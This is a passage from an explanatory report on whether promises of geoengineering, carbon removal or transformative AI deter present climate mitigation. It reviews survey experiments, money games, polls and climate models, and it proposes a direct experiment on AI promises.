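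The messages had little effect on support for eight policies, including a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and stricter fuel standards. Reading both messages raised support by 0.05 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. A rise of this size would move someone from the middle of the group past only about 2% of the others. There was weak evidence that information about geoengineering raised support among people who initially had little concern about global warming.

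The text had a clearer effect on beliefs. Participants read that scientists were studying geoengineering, along with a description of its benefits and risks. Their confidence that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and their worry that failing to cut emissions would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies rose by 0.20 standard deviations.

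These beliefs changed, but people's views on policy barely did. Many people may already have firm opinions on carbon taxes that a paragraph and a picture will not change.

### Expecting others to relax

A survey cannot show how people behave when the outcome also depends on others. Economists study this with games played for real money. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, explain a game that they first reported in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). Five people play online, four as citizens and one as the policymaker:

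1. Each citizen receives 100 tokens, worth a cent each, and the policymaker receives 60. A disaster will destroy all the tokens unless the citizens together give up 160 of theirs, or 40 each.
2. A computer sets the chance that geoengineering will work at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and tells only the policymaker.
3. The policymaker decides whether to use it. It costs nothing and cannot do any harm. If it works, it prevents the disaster completely.
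4. The citizens learn whether the policymaker used it, but not whether it worked. They then decide how much to contribute.

Conditions in this game were unusually favorable to moral hazard, because geoengineering was free, harmless and completely effective when it worked. But relying on it would have left citizens with fewer tokens on average. If everyone contributes 40 tokens, each citizen keeps 60 for certain. A citizen who contributes nothing leaves the group short and keeps 100 tokens only if geoengineering works. With an average chance of 50%, the expected value is 50 tokens.

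The citizens contributed the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a follow-up experiment, Andrews and colleagues withheld the possible odds from half of the citizens so that they could be too hopeful. They also added groups that never heard of geoengineering. Citizens gave about 50 tokens in every version, and only slightly less when the instructions mentioned geoengineering.

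The policymakers acted as though they expected otherwise. Although using geoengineering could only help, just 39% of them used it when it had a 10% chance of working, compared with 99% when it had a 90% chance.

Suppose a group has a 60% chance of raising enough tokens. Adding a remedy that works 10% of the time increases its chance of survival to 64%. If the policymaker believes that the remedy will make the citizens relax and lower their chance of raising enough to 50%, the policymaker expects the remedy to reduce the group's chance of survival to 55%, and withholds it. If the citizens would not have relaxed, withholding the remedy lowers the group's chance of survival by four percentage points. If the remedy works 90% of the time, the same belief gives the policymaker no reason to withhold it, because the group would have a 95% chance of survival even if the citizens relaxed.

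Unfounded mistrust can therefore do harm. A government that wrongly expects the public to relax may refuse to fund research into a useful remedy, or keep quiet about one that works. An official with the same fear about AI might play down a tool that could help.

Mistrust may not have been the only reason players withheld the remedy in the game. Some may have thought that a remedy with a 10% chance was not worth using. The policymakers were ordinary people recruited online, and real officials have other reasons to hesitate over solar geoengineering, such as the danger of changing rainfall.

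### Games in which the remedy can do harm

In two other games, the prospect of geoengineering led players to contribute more. For *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), Cherry, Kroll and colleagues recruited 120 American students, who played 15 rounds in groups of three. In each round, every player had 100 units of money and could invest some to reduce damage to the whole group. From the sixth round on, some groups could also use geoengineering after seeing how much everyone had invested. Geoengineering was free, but too much of it was as harmful as too little, and each player had a different ideal amount. The highest amount any player chose applied to everyone in the group.

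In the first five rounds, when nobody had the option of geoengineering, both sets of players invested about 48 units each. Players usually invest less as such games go on. In the last ten rounds, those without the option averaged 32.6 units, while those with it averaged 41.0, or 26% more. The prospect of geoengineering slowed the decline in effort but did not raise effort above its starting level. Simply changing the rules may have revived some players' interest, and the other groups had no such change.

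Cherry and colleagues think that players invested more in preventing damage to protect themselves from each other's geoengineering. The groups used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, and the player who preferred the largest amount was usually responsible. The more a group had invested in prevention, the less geoengineering that player would want. A country would be reasoning similarly if it cut its emissions so that a neighbour had no need to dim the sun.

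In this game, everyone knew what geoengineering would do. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) made the outcome uncertain. The experiment divided 104 students into groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. Each token that a player contributed protected 1% of what everyone had left, so 100 tokens removed the danger. If a group fell short, any one member could use geoengineering for free, which would either save everyone's remaining tokens or destroy them all. The players knew the odds before they contributed.

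| Chance that geoengineering works | Average contribution per group | Groups that removed all danger | Players who chose to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |

When geoengineering was a gamble, groups contributed about 20% more than groups without it, and were four or five times as likely to remove all the danger. Players had good reason to worry that someone in their group would gamble with everyone's money. At 50% odds, about 15% of players chose to use geoengineering. If players decide independently, a group of four has about a 49% chance of including at least one player who would use it. At 10% odds, the chance is about 25%.

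At 90% odds, contributions fell by 16%. The fall was not statistically significant, but with only 36 group results and no equivalence test, this does not show that a nearly safe remedy has no effect. In one of the more detailed comparisons, players who started with 33 tokens while others in their group had 67 did contribute significantly less.

Players were also right to contribute less, given those odds. If nobody contributed and somebody used geoengineering, each player could expect to keep 45 of an average 50 tokens. Removing the danger through contributions would have left each with 25. On average, then, players would have done best to contribute nothing and rely on geoengineering. They still contributed 65 tokens per group, so they reduced their contributions by much less than the odds justified.

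### Frightening and pleasant remedies

A drastic remedy can make a problem seem more serious. People may also act because they want to avoid needing the remedy or to stop others from using it without their consent.

A pleasant remedy gives them neither reason. It might still suggest that the problem is serious, but also that the problem is under control. The 2017 experiment on carbon removal fits this account, since most of the methods it described made climate change seem less threatening. The game with risky geoengineering also fits, because the extra effort disappeared once the remedy was almost sure to work.

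However, a remedy's pleasantness is not enough on its own to weaken effort. Planting forests is not frightening, yet it did not make the threat seem smaller. The remedy in Andrews and colleagues' game was also harmless, and the citizens still did their share. Unlike the players who faced 90% odds, they did not know how likely the remedy was to work. People may reduce their efforts only if they believe a remedy is both safe and likely to succeed.

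The clarion-call results for solar geoengineering are therefore a poor guide to how the public will react to cheerful promises that AI will solve climate change. The games suggest that people would be more likely to relax their efforts if they found such a promise credible, but a game with tokens cannot show how large this effect would be.

### Repeated messages, ministers and companies

Most of these experiments measure the effect of reading one short text. Someone who hears the same promise for ten years might react more strongly, or might learn to discount it. Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods*, studied a six-week online course. Participants came to accept carbon removal more but also to examine it more critically. However, 366 people answered the survey before the course and only 83 afterwards,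 and the researchers could match the before and after answers of just 29. Participants also already knew and cared more about the subject than most people, so the study is weak evidence of how a long publicity campaign would affect the general public.

The texts were also mostly balanced. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024) that extreme messages can produce moral hazard or its opposite, while sensible descriptions produce neither. A company that sells a remedy has little reason to describe the remedy's risks as carefully as a researcher would, so its messages may be closer to the optimistic text that Raimi and colleagues used.

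A loss of two or three percentage points of support would decide a close referendum, but an experiment with a few hundred people in each group could easily miss an effect that small.

The larger gap is that almost all the participants were members of the public. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, the four-group experiment of 2024, concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research on solar geoengineering. In an online discussion of the paper, Corry (2025) called this "a huge leap", because it assumes that public opinion decides whether mitigation suffers. Wagner similarly told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want.

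Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo accept that their results may not apply to decision-makers, but argue that politicians in many countries respond to voters to some degree, so a public that does not become complacent may constrain its leaders. This constraint is weakest for decisions that voters hardly notice, such as the assumptions in a government's emissions plan.

Evidence on experts is limited. In a 2019 survey by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, ordinary people showed moral hazard in their answers about climate engineering, but experts did not. This result may not extend to policymakers, because experts know how far the technology is from working, while a finance minister may know no more about it than a voter.

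The prospect of a breakthrough could change what companies do even if it changed nobody's opinion. In Acemoglu and Rafey's model, a power company cancels a clean plant because it expects a breakthrough to lower the carbon tax. Its managers can be as worried about the climate as before, so their survey answers would stay the same. To detect this kind of deterrence, researchers would have to study investment decisions and what companies expect future governments to do.

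## What experiments and polls on AI show

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) came closest to testing whether a promise about AI can weaken present effort. Unlike the geoengineering experiments, it had some participants read about AI. It analysed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Four groups read a short text that was either positive or negative about AI's effect on the environment and cited either a scientific study or a news article. A control group read nothing about AI.

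### A promise of more efficient buildings

Readers of the positive text learned that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power, it could cut the buildings' energy use by 40% and their emissions by up to 90%. The negative text compared AI's electricity demand with that of whole countries, such as Ireland. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer on scales from -100 to 100.

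| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | -29.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | -6.3 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | -4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Preference for an AI-enabled thermostat | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of paying for a chatbot | +8.0 | -4.1 (not significant) |

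The fall in support for stricter rules is the closest result here to deterrence, because such rules would restrain a source of emissions. But the fall is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (one-sided p = 0.069), and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. Support was also high in the control group, at 41.7. Among people whose text cited a news article, support fell by a statistically significant 6.0 points, but this could be chance, since the source cited made little difference to most other answers.

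Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling are also present effort, since they pay for energy savings now. The positive text therefore raised one kind of effort while perhaps lowering another. But people who have just read that AI saves energy in buildings have an obvious reason to favour this subsidy.

The study did not measure support for emission cuts. The positive text described modest efficiency gains, far short of transformative AI, and said the largest savings would depend on policy, so it gave readers no reason to conclude that AI would make policy unnecessary.

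Reading about buildings also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, although the two technologies have little in common. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people think of AI as a single category. If they are right, news of AI's success in mathematics could make people more hopeful about the climate even if they have heard nothing about AI and carbon.

### Faith in scientific progress

Psychologists in the Netherlands have tested the effects of a broader hope, about scientific progress in general. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (Meijers and Rutjens, 2014) reports four experiments in which people who read that science was advancing rapidly were less inclined to protect the environment. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) is an earlier and more detailed account of the same experiments.

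In three of the experiments, participants read one of two invented newspaper articles. The optimistic version described better treatments for HIV and cancer, and presented electric cars and floating cities as solutions to climate change. The doubtful version described progress as often too slow to solve urgent problems. In one experiment, with 41 students, readers of the optimistic article scored 5.15 out of 7 on environmental attitudes and intentions, compared with 5.95 for readers of the doubtful one. In another, 84 students imagined running a polluting factory and decided how often to switch on its expensive filters. Readers of the optimistic article chose to run them 70% of the time, and readers of the doubtful one chose 83%.

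Meijers and Rutjens attribute the result to people's desire to see the world as orderly, not to the students' estimates of when science would fix the climate. In their theory, people can get a sense of order from their own actions or from something outside them, such as God or science, so confidence in science leaves less need to create order by acting responsibly. In the factory experiment, the difference disappeared among students who had first recalled an event that they had fully controlled.

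If this explanation is right, a promise that AI will cure cancer could weaken effort on climate change, even among people who don't expect AI to help with the climate. That drop in effort would come from a feeling of order and not from AI's prospects, so it would not be justified substitution.

The evidence is weak, however. None of the experiments had a neutral group, so the doubtful article may have raised effort without the optimistic one lowering it. The groups also had only about 20 people each, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The reported difference in attitudes was about one standard deviation, which is very large for the effect of a single article. When small studies find an effect, they usually overestimate its size.

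The theory also did poorly in a larger test. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen et al., 2018) repeated, with 829 participants in the Netherlands and the United States, a well-known experiment in which people who felt less control over their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The study did not repeat the environmental experiments, whose results could still be right for some other reason.

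### Good news about emissions

*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) concerns progress that had already happened. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about efforts to reduce global emissions. The optimistic message left people feeling less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to act than the pessimistic one did. This comparison doesn't show whether the optimistic message weakened motivation or the pessimistic one strengthened it.

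In *Good news about good news?*, Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024) re-examined the question with 2,001 Americans. They criticised the earlier experiment for asking people how the message had affected them, which may have encouraged the answers its researchers expected. Their own participants first took a quiz, and most were too pessimistic. For example, 92% underestimated how far the cost of solar power had fallen. The researchers then told randomly chosen participants some of the correct answers.

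Good news had no significant average effect on worry about climate change, willingness to pay higher taxes, or the share of a possible $100 prize that people would donate to a climate group. But it also did not make people more confident that the world would cut emissions in time, so the experiment cannot show how greater confidence would affect these outcomes.

Chiancone and colleagues use a simple model to explain why good news could work in either direction. A person who cares only about results contributes to a project if:

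δ × B > c

Here B is what success is worth to that person, c is the cost of contributing, and δ is how much the contribution raises the chance of success. Suppose a town is raising money for a flood barrier worth $1,000 to a resident, and a contribution costs $20. A resident who thinks the project is hopeless has a δ of zero and gives nothing. If good news makes the barrier achievable, and the contribution now raises its chances by 3 percentage points, giving is worth $30 and the resident contributes. If the resident hears instead that a billionaire will build the barrier regardless, δ is again zero.

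AI companies could promise that AI will make each solar panel or hour of research more productive, which would raise δ, or that superintelligence will repair the climate regardless of what anyone does now, which would lower it. The positive text in the experiment on buildings was mostly of the first kind.

### Warnings of catastrophe and present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about AI destroying humanity cause a different kind of neglect, by distracting people from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which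 saw none.

Warnings of an AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

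This is good evidence against the idea that a new danger crowds out attention to an older one, but it does not show whether expecting AI to solve a problem makes people complacent about it. A person who expects AI to solve climate change has no new danger to worry about, and may go on thinking about the climate just as often while seeing less need to act.

The same data could be used to study complacency further, at least towards AI's own risks. One group read only headlines about AI's benefits, but the paper's main text does not give the effect of those headlines. The experiments also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, and the second asked about support for AI policies. The data are public, so another researcher could check whether the positive headlines made people less willing to sign.

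### How many people expect a rescue

Few Americans seem confident that technology will solve climate change. In March 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how likely it was that, 30 years from now, new technology would address most of the problems climate change causes in the United States. The question did not mention AI. Pew asked it only of the three-quarters of adults who think climate change is doing at least some harm today. Of these, 20% said extremely or very likely, 44% somewhat likely, and 34% unlikely. The 20% represent about 15% of all adults, not counting any who would have given the same answer but were not asked.

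People can believe in technology without rejecting other measures. When Pew asked the same people about major changes to everyday life, 51% thought it extremely or very likely that the country would need them. Deterrence would affect the people who expected technology to make such changes unnecessary, but the published totals do not show how many there were.

Answers to broader questions vary with the wording. Verasight's *About a quarter of Americans think technology can solve all of humanity's* (2026) reports that 27% agreed that all of humanity's problems have a technological solution, while 47% disagreed. But when University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers asked about using AI in science, 65.9% agreed that it would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits. Respondents could agree with that statement without expecting AI to help with carbon dioxide.

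People are more pessimistic in polls specifically about AI and the environment. In EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, about a third of Americans thought AI would hurt the environment more than help it. Only 21% of people in cities and 14% in rural areas thought it would help more than hurt.

Hopes for medicine are more common. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists medical advances as a benefit Americans expected from AI, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found them optimistic about scientific advances, although pessimism about AI outweighed optimism overall. But expecting AI to help find new drugs is a much weaker belief than expecting it to end cancer or prevent the next pandemic, and only the stronger belief would give people much reason to neglect hospitals or vaccines.

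Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on AI and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A promise from an unpopular industry may persuade few voters, but it could still affect policy if ministers and investors are among those who believe it.

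### What people do with their savings

People may reveal their expectations more honestly with money than in a poll. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would already be high. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract money. Long-term rates were low at the time, which suggested that most investors did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

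In the standard model behind this argument, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly:

impatience + θ × growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

The symbol θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1 and impatience and growth are both 1%, the rate is 2%. If people came to expect either growth of 4% or a 3% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would rise to 5%.

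Such a rise would weaken the case for protecting the distant future, even if nobody expected AI to help with the climate. In the earlier formula, avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth 40D at a discount rate of 2% but about 18D at 5%. Long-lived wind farms and sea walls would also cost more to finance.

Interest rates are a crude measure of belief in AI, however. Government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations also affect them, and heavy investment in data centres could push them up even if nobody expected AI to be transformative. Rates also reflect what investors expect on average, so a small group could be convinced that AI will change everything, and could have stopped saving for retirement, without visibly affecting the bond market. To find out whether believers act on their beliefs, researchers would have to ask the same people about their AI forecasts and their financial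 decisions, and follow both over time.

### How AI differs from geoengineering

The geoengineering results may not carry over to AI, because the two remedies differ in ways that could strengthen or weaken deterrence. The reasons to expect stronger deterrence are:

- AI might help with many problems, while solar geoengineering could only cool the planet. One hopeful belief about AI could therefore weaken effort on climate change, disease and AI safety together.
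- People can watch AI improve. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. Solar geoengineering is something that most people can only read about.
- Governments would have to decide to spray particles into the stratosphere, and voters could object. Companies are building AI for other reasons, so relying on it does not seem to require any decision.
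- Hopes for AI are harder to disprove. Poor results from the ocean experiments damaged the case for fertilising the sea with iron, but if one AI model fails to invent cheap carbon removal, people can put their hopes in the next.

Other differences should weaken it:

- AI causes some of the emissions that it is supposed to remove. People who blame data centres for pollution or high electricity bills are unlikely to see AI as a rescuer.
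- Many people distrust it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 76% said that they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever.
- Democrats, who give climate policy most of its support, are more doubtful than Republicans. EPIC found that 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans expect AI to do the environment more harm than good.

Fear of AI could have either effect, depending on the problem. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later poll with the same title as the 2025 one, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fear of AI gives people a reason to support AI safety but much less reason to cut emissions, because cutting emissions would not stop anyone from building AI. In the geoengineering games, by contrast, players could make the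 dangerous remedy unnecessary by contributing more.

### A direct test

An experiment could measure deterrence by AI directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of six texts of equal length:

- a text on an unrelated subject
- a text on climate change that mentions no remedy
- a text on modest energy savings from AI
- a confident forecast that AI will make carbon removal almost free by 2040
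- the same forecast with its odds and the main obstacles
- the same confident forecast, but crediting human engineers and leaving out AI

Comparing the confident AI forecast with the text on climate change alone would show what effect the forecast has beyond reminding people of the problem. Comparing it with the forecast about human engineers would show whether people respond differently when the promised remedy comes from AI. The text with odds and obstacles would show whether honest descriptions of AI are as harmless as balanced descriptions of geoengineering seem to be.

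The researchers would first have to check that the texts change what people expect. They could do this in a separate pilot study, to avoid revealing the purpose of the main one, by asking how likely AI is to solve most of the climate problem by 2050. In the main study, participants would read a text, rate their support for a carbon tax and for closing coal plants, and decide how much of a real lottery prize to give to a climate group. They could also sign up for a campaign's newsletter, which Merk and Wagner consider a better sign of commitment than a public "like" because it is private and takes more effort. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

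To help separate justified substitution from an excessive response, the survey could also ask about one measure that helps soon, such as flood warnings, and one that helps much later, such as protecting the coastline of 2100. People who weigh AI's prospects sensibly should lose more interest in the later measure. If they lose interest in both equally, they are probably just becoming complacent.

Researchers could also compare the size of the response with the change in belief. Suppose a text raises people's estimate of the chance that a complete AI solution is possible from 10% to 30%, and they think such a solution, if possible, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. With a discount rate of 2% and a decay rate of 0.5%, the value of avoiding a tonne of emissions should fall by about 14%, so a 40% drop in donations would be far too large. This tests only whether people respond sensibly to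 what they now believe, since the 30% estimate itself might be much too high.

An experiment testing whether hope for AI lowers support for mitigation would need a larger sample than most earlier studies had. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. But a text is likely to affect support for mitigation less than it affects hope for AI. If a text raises hope by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of hope lowers support by 0.25 standard deviations, support falls by only 0.1 standard deviations. Having the same chance of detecting that difference takes about 1,570 people in each group.

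To rule out an effect of that size with an equivalence test, the researchers would need slightly more people, about 1,710 per group. If 15% drop out or fail attention checks, they would need to recruit about 12,000 people in total. At the 75 cents per person that Brodeur and colleagues paid, this would cost about $9,000, plus the website's fees and the lottery prizes.

Even this experiment would leave out the people whose decisions matter most. A smaller version could ask energy officials, investors and company planners to divide a budget between projects after seeing either an early or a late forecast of transformative AI. Both forecasts could be real, since experts disagree widely. With 200 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. It would miss small effects, but it would still be worth running because a few officials and investors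 control so much of the spending.

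## How promised carbon removal entered climate targets and models

A promised technology can weaken climate policy through the computer models that help governments choose their targets, even if voters and ministers stay as worried as before. Almost all modelled scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C include carbon removal, much of it from facilities that nobody has built yet. This later removal allows higher emissions now.

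### How later removal makes room for emissions now

Integrated assessment models combine the economy, energy use and the climate, and many of them search for the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal. A promise of removal can pass through such a model into policy in six steps:

1. Modellers set a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can emit and still meet the goal.
2. They assume that large-scale removal will be available later in the century.
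3. Discounting makes the late removal look cheap. At 5% a year, a removal that costs $200 in 45 years' time counts as about $22 today, so it beats a $100 emission cut. At 1% a year it counts as about $128, and the cut is cheaper.
4. The cheapest path therefore has higher emissions over the next few decades, and removal makes up for them afterwards.
5. Governments base their near-term targets on that path.
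6. Nobody builds the removal plants, and the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air.

To see how the trade works, suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, has 500 billion tonnes left in its carbon budget, and cuts emissions by the same amount each year until they reach zero. Any removal happens after that point.

| Removal assumed later | Years until emissions reach zero | Emissions in year ten | Excess if removal fails |
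|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 24.0 billion tonnes | None |
| 200 billion tonnes | 35 | 28.6 billion tonnes | 200 billion tonnes |
| 400 billion tonnes | 45 | 31.1 billion tonnes | 400 billion tonnes |

Each tonne of assumed removal allows one more tonne of emissions beforehand. The last row could represent planners who expect AI to make removal so cheap that the world will build twice as much of it. They would need to change only one assumption in the model, without changing the climate goal or persuading the public of anything.

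The later planners discover that carbon removal has failed, the harder it is to correct course. If they count on 200 billion tonnes of removal and learn after ten years that it won't happen, they have 11 years left to bring emissions to zero. Had they never counted on removal, they would have 15 years left at that point. If they find out after 17 years, they have already used up the whole carbon budget.

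In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (2021), Grant, Hawkes and colleagues measured this effect by running the same global model with and without carbon removal, with warming limited to about 1.75°C. The table shows the cheapest level of emissions in 2030, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Discount rate | With removal | Without removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 | 10.7 |
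| 3% | 24.2 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 12.1 |

At a 5% discount rate, the prospect of removal more than doubles the emissions the model allows in 2030. The discount rate matters much less without removal, because the budget then leaves little choice about when to cut.

On the path without removal, emissions would have had to fall by about 11% a year during the 2020s, and the transition would have cost about 3% of the world's income over the century instead of 1%. Governments might never have attempted cuts this difficult, so the gap between the two paths overstates how much effort the prospect of removal has deterred.

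Choosing the path with removal would be justified substitution if removal were as certain as most models assume. When Grant and colleagues gave removal a 20% chance of failing completely, the best plan cut 2030 emissions by a further 3 to 17 billion tonnes. The upper figure roughly equals the gap between the two paths at a 5% discount rate. A modest chance of failure can therefore justify much more present effort, because if removal fails, the world cannot go back and make the cuts it skipped.

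*Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) describes a similar substitution in a model of the European Union. The target was an 80% cut in emissions between 1990 and 2050. One version of the model could use bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide. In that version, the best cut in emissions was 36% rather than 87% for buildings, and 65% rather than 78% for industry. Almost 90% of the carbon dioxide removal from bioenergy replaced emissions cuts elsewhere.

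If those plants were never built, Europe could not quickly make up for their absence, because it would have spent decades putting up less efficient buildings that it would then have to renovate or replace.

The six steps are weakest where they connect the model to the government. McLaren accepts that models do not determine what governments do, but argues that models reflect and influence what policymakers expect. A government that ignores the models may have emissions far above either path for reasons unrelated to removal.

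### A succession of promised technologies

Other technologies made climate goals look easier to reach before carbon removal did. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson divide the history of climate policy into five periods, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own favoured technologies.

| Period | How people stated the goal | Promised technologies |
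|---|---|---|
| Rio summit, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power |
| Kyoto summit, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at fossil fuel plants |
| Copenhagen summit, 2009 | Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon capture, with bioenergy versions beginning to appear |
| Durban and Doha summits, 2011–2012 | Stay within a total carbon budget | Bioenergy with carbon capture and other forms of removal |
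| Paris summit, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | A wider range of removal, including machines that take carbon dioxide from the air |

How a climate target is stated affects which technologies seem useful. A machine that removes carbon dioxide in 2080 does not help a country keep a promise to cut its emissions by 20% by 2010, but under a total carbon budget it can cancel out a tonne emitted in 2010. Better models also made it easier to calculate how later removal could offset earlier emissions, and bioenergy with carbon capture was easier to model than other kinds of removal.

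McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise made gradual policies look adequate, and that the resulting delay created demand for the next promise. Carbon capture was supposed to cut emissions from fossil fuel power plants by up to 90%. Few companies built it at scale, but the idea that a plant could be "ready" for carbon capture helped developers keep building new fossil fuel plants. Modellers first included carbon removal as a way to save money, but because emissions kept rising, it became almost the only way to meet the goal in their models. McLaren and Markusson expect modellers to turn to solar geoengineering next.

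In this account, delay can happen without anyone lying or intending it. An engineer can believe in a technology, a modeller can include it in good faith, and a minister can choose the cheapest plan. McLaren and Markusson think the delay may become visible only in hindsight.

The history is good evidence that promises and delay occurred together, but weaker evidence that the promises caused the delay. Cost and political opposition could have held back emission cuts anyway, leaving modellers to look for technologies that could still make the goal possible. McLaren and Markusson believe influence ran in both directions, and they do not estimate how much of the delay each cause explains. Most of their national examples come from the United Kingdom. They also say little about wind and solar power, so their list may make technological promises look less reliable than they have been.

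### How much warming deterrence could cause

McLaren estimated how much extra carbon the promise of removal could leave in the air by 2100. The study calls the result a "plausible worst case", and covers three routes:

- **Failed removal.** Planners use future removal in place of emission cuts, and the removal never happens.
- **Side effects.** Removal projects cause new emissions. For example, an oil company may inject captured carbon dioxide into an old field to force out more oil. For each extra barrel, this stores about 82 kilograms of carbon, but producing and burning the oil releases 117 to 155 kilograms.
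- **Imagined offsets.** Several people count on the same removal, or on removal that nobody has planned. If volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes of carbon, then the volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys the credits may each feel free to emit 100 tonnes. Together they would emit 400 tonnes against 100 tonnes of removal.

The estimates are in billions of tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the totals equal roughly 1,400 to 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

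| Route | Little removal promised | Much removal promised |
|---|---|---|
| Failed removal | 50 | 229 |
| Side effects | 25 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 182 |
| Total | 371 | 545 |

Imagined offsets shrink as promised removal grows, because planned removal has then already replaced more of the expensive cuts that people might have avoided.

The total would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming under the middle estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon. Warming would reach the study's headline maximum of 1.4°C only with both the largest total and a very sensitive climate.

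Three assumptions account for most of the result: 70% of promised removal replaces emission cuts, none of the promised removal works, and people still believe in it for most of the century. McLaren took the 70% figure from comparisons between models, and one alternative method gives a range of 35% to 84%. McLaren cites fusion power, which has long remained decades away, as a reason to take seriously the possibility that people will keep believing in removal that doesn't work.

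The third assumption matters most when little removal is promised. McLaren identified the cuts that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, since advocates often say removal will be cheaper than that. He then subtracted emissions within the carbon budget and removal already counted, and treated all the remaining expensive cuts as lost. These cuts make up 80% of the lower total. They are an estimate of how much effort people might be tempted to abandon, but they are not evidence that people would abandon all of it.

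McLaren's central estimate is 444 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 0.7°C of extra warming. If half the promised removal arrived and people abandoned only a quarter of the expensive emissions cuts, the estimate would fall to about 203 billion tonnes, or 0.3°C. The study also leaves out any clarion-call effect, which would lower the total further.

Grant and colleagues reached a similar figure by another method. In one of their scenarios, planners in each decade expect carbon removal to arrive in the next, but it never does. The world then exceeds its temperature goal by 0.2 to 0.3°C.

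In *Beyond 'doing both'*, Markusson draws on both studies to suggest that deterrence "could be causing" the world to overshoot 1.5°C by a further 0.3 to 1.5°C. But the studies calculated what would happen under certain assumptions rather than measuring deterrence that had already occurred.

### Why researchers disagree about the evidence

A 2023 review by Wim Carton and colleagues found that researchers disagree about carbon removal partly because they differ on what counts as evidence, according to *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce, 2023).

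Some studies, such as the survey experiments, look for a change in individuals. Their results vary with study design and may reveal little about how a ministry or an oil company makes decisions. Others examine models, institutions and economic interests. The review found that deterrence happens automatically in the models, because any removal added to a fixed carbon budget displaces emission cuts.

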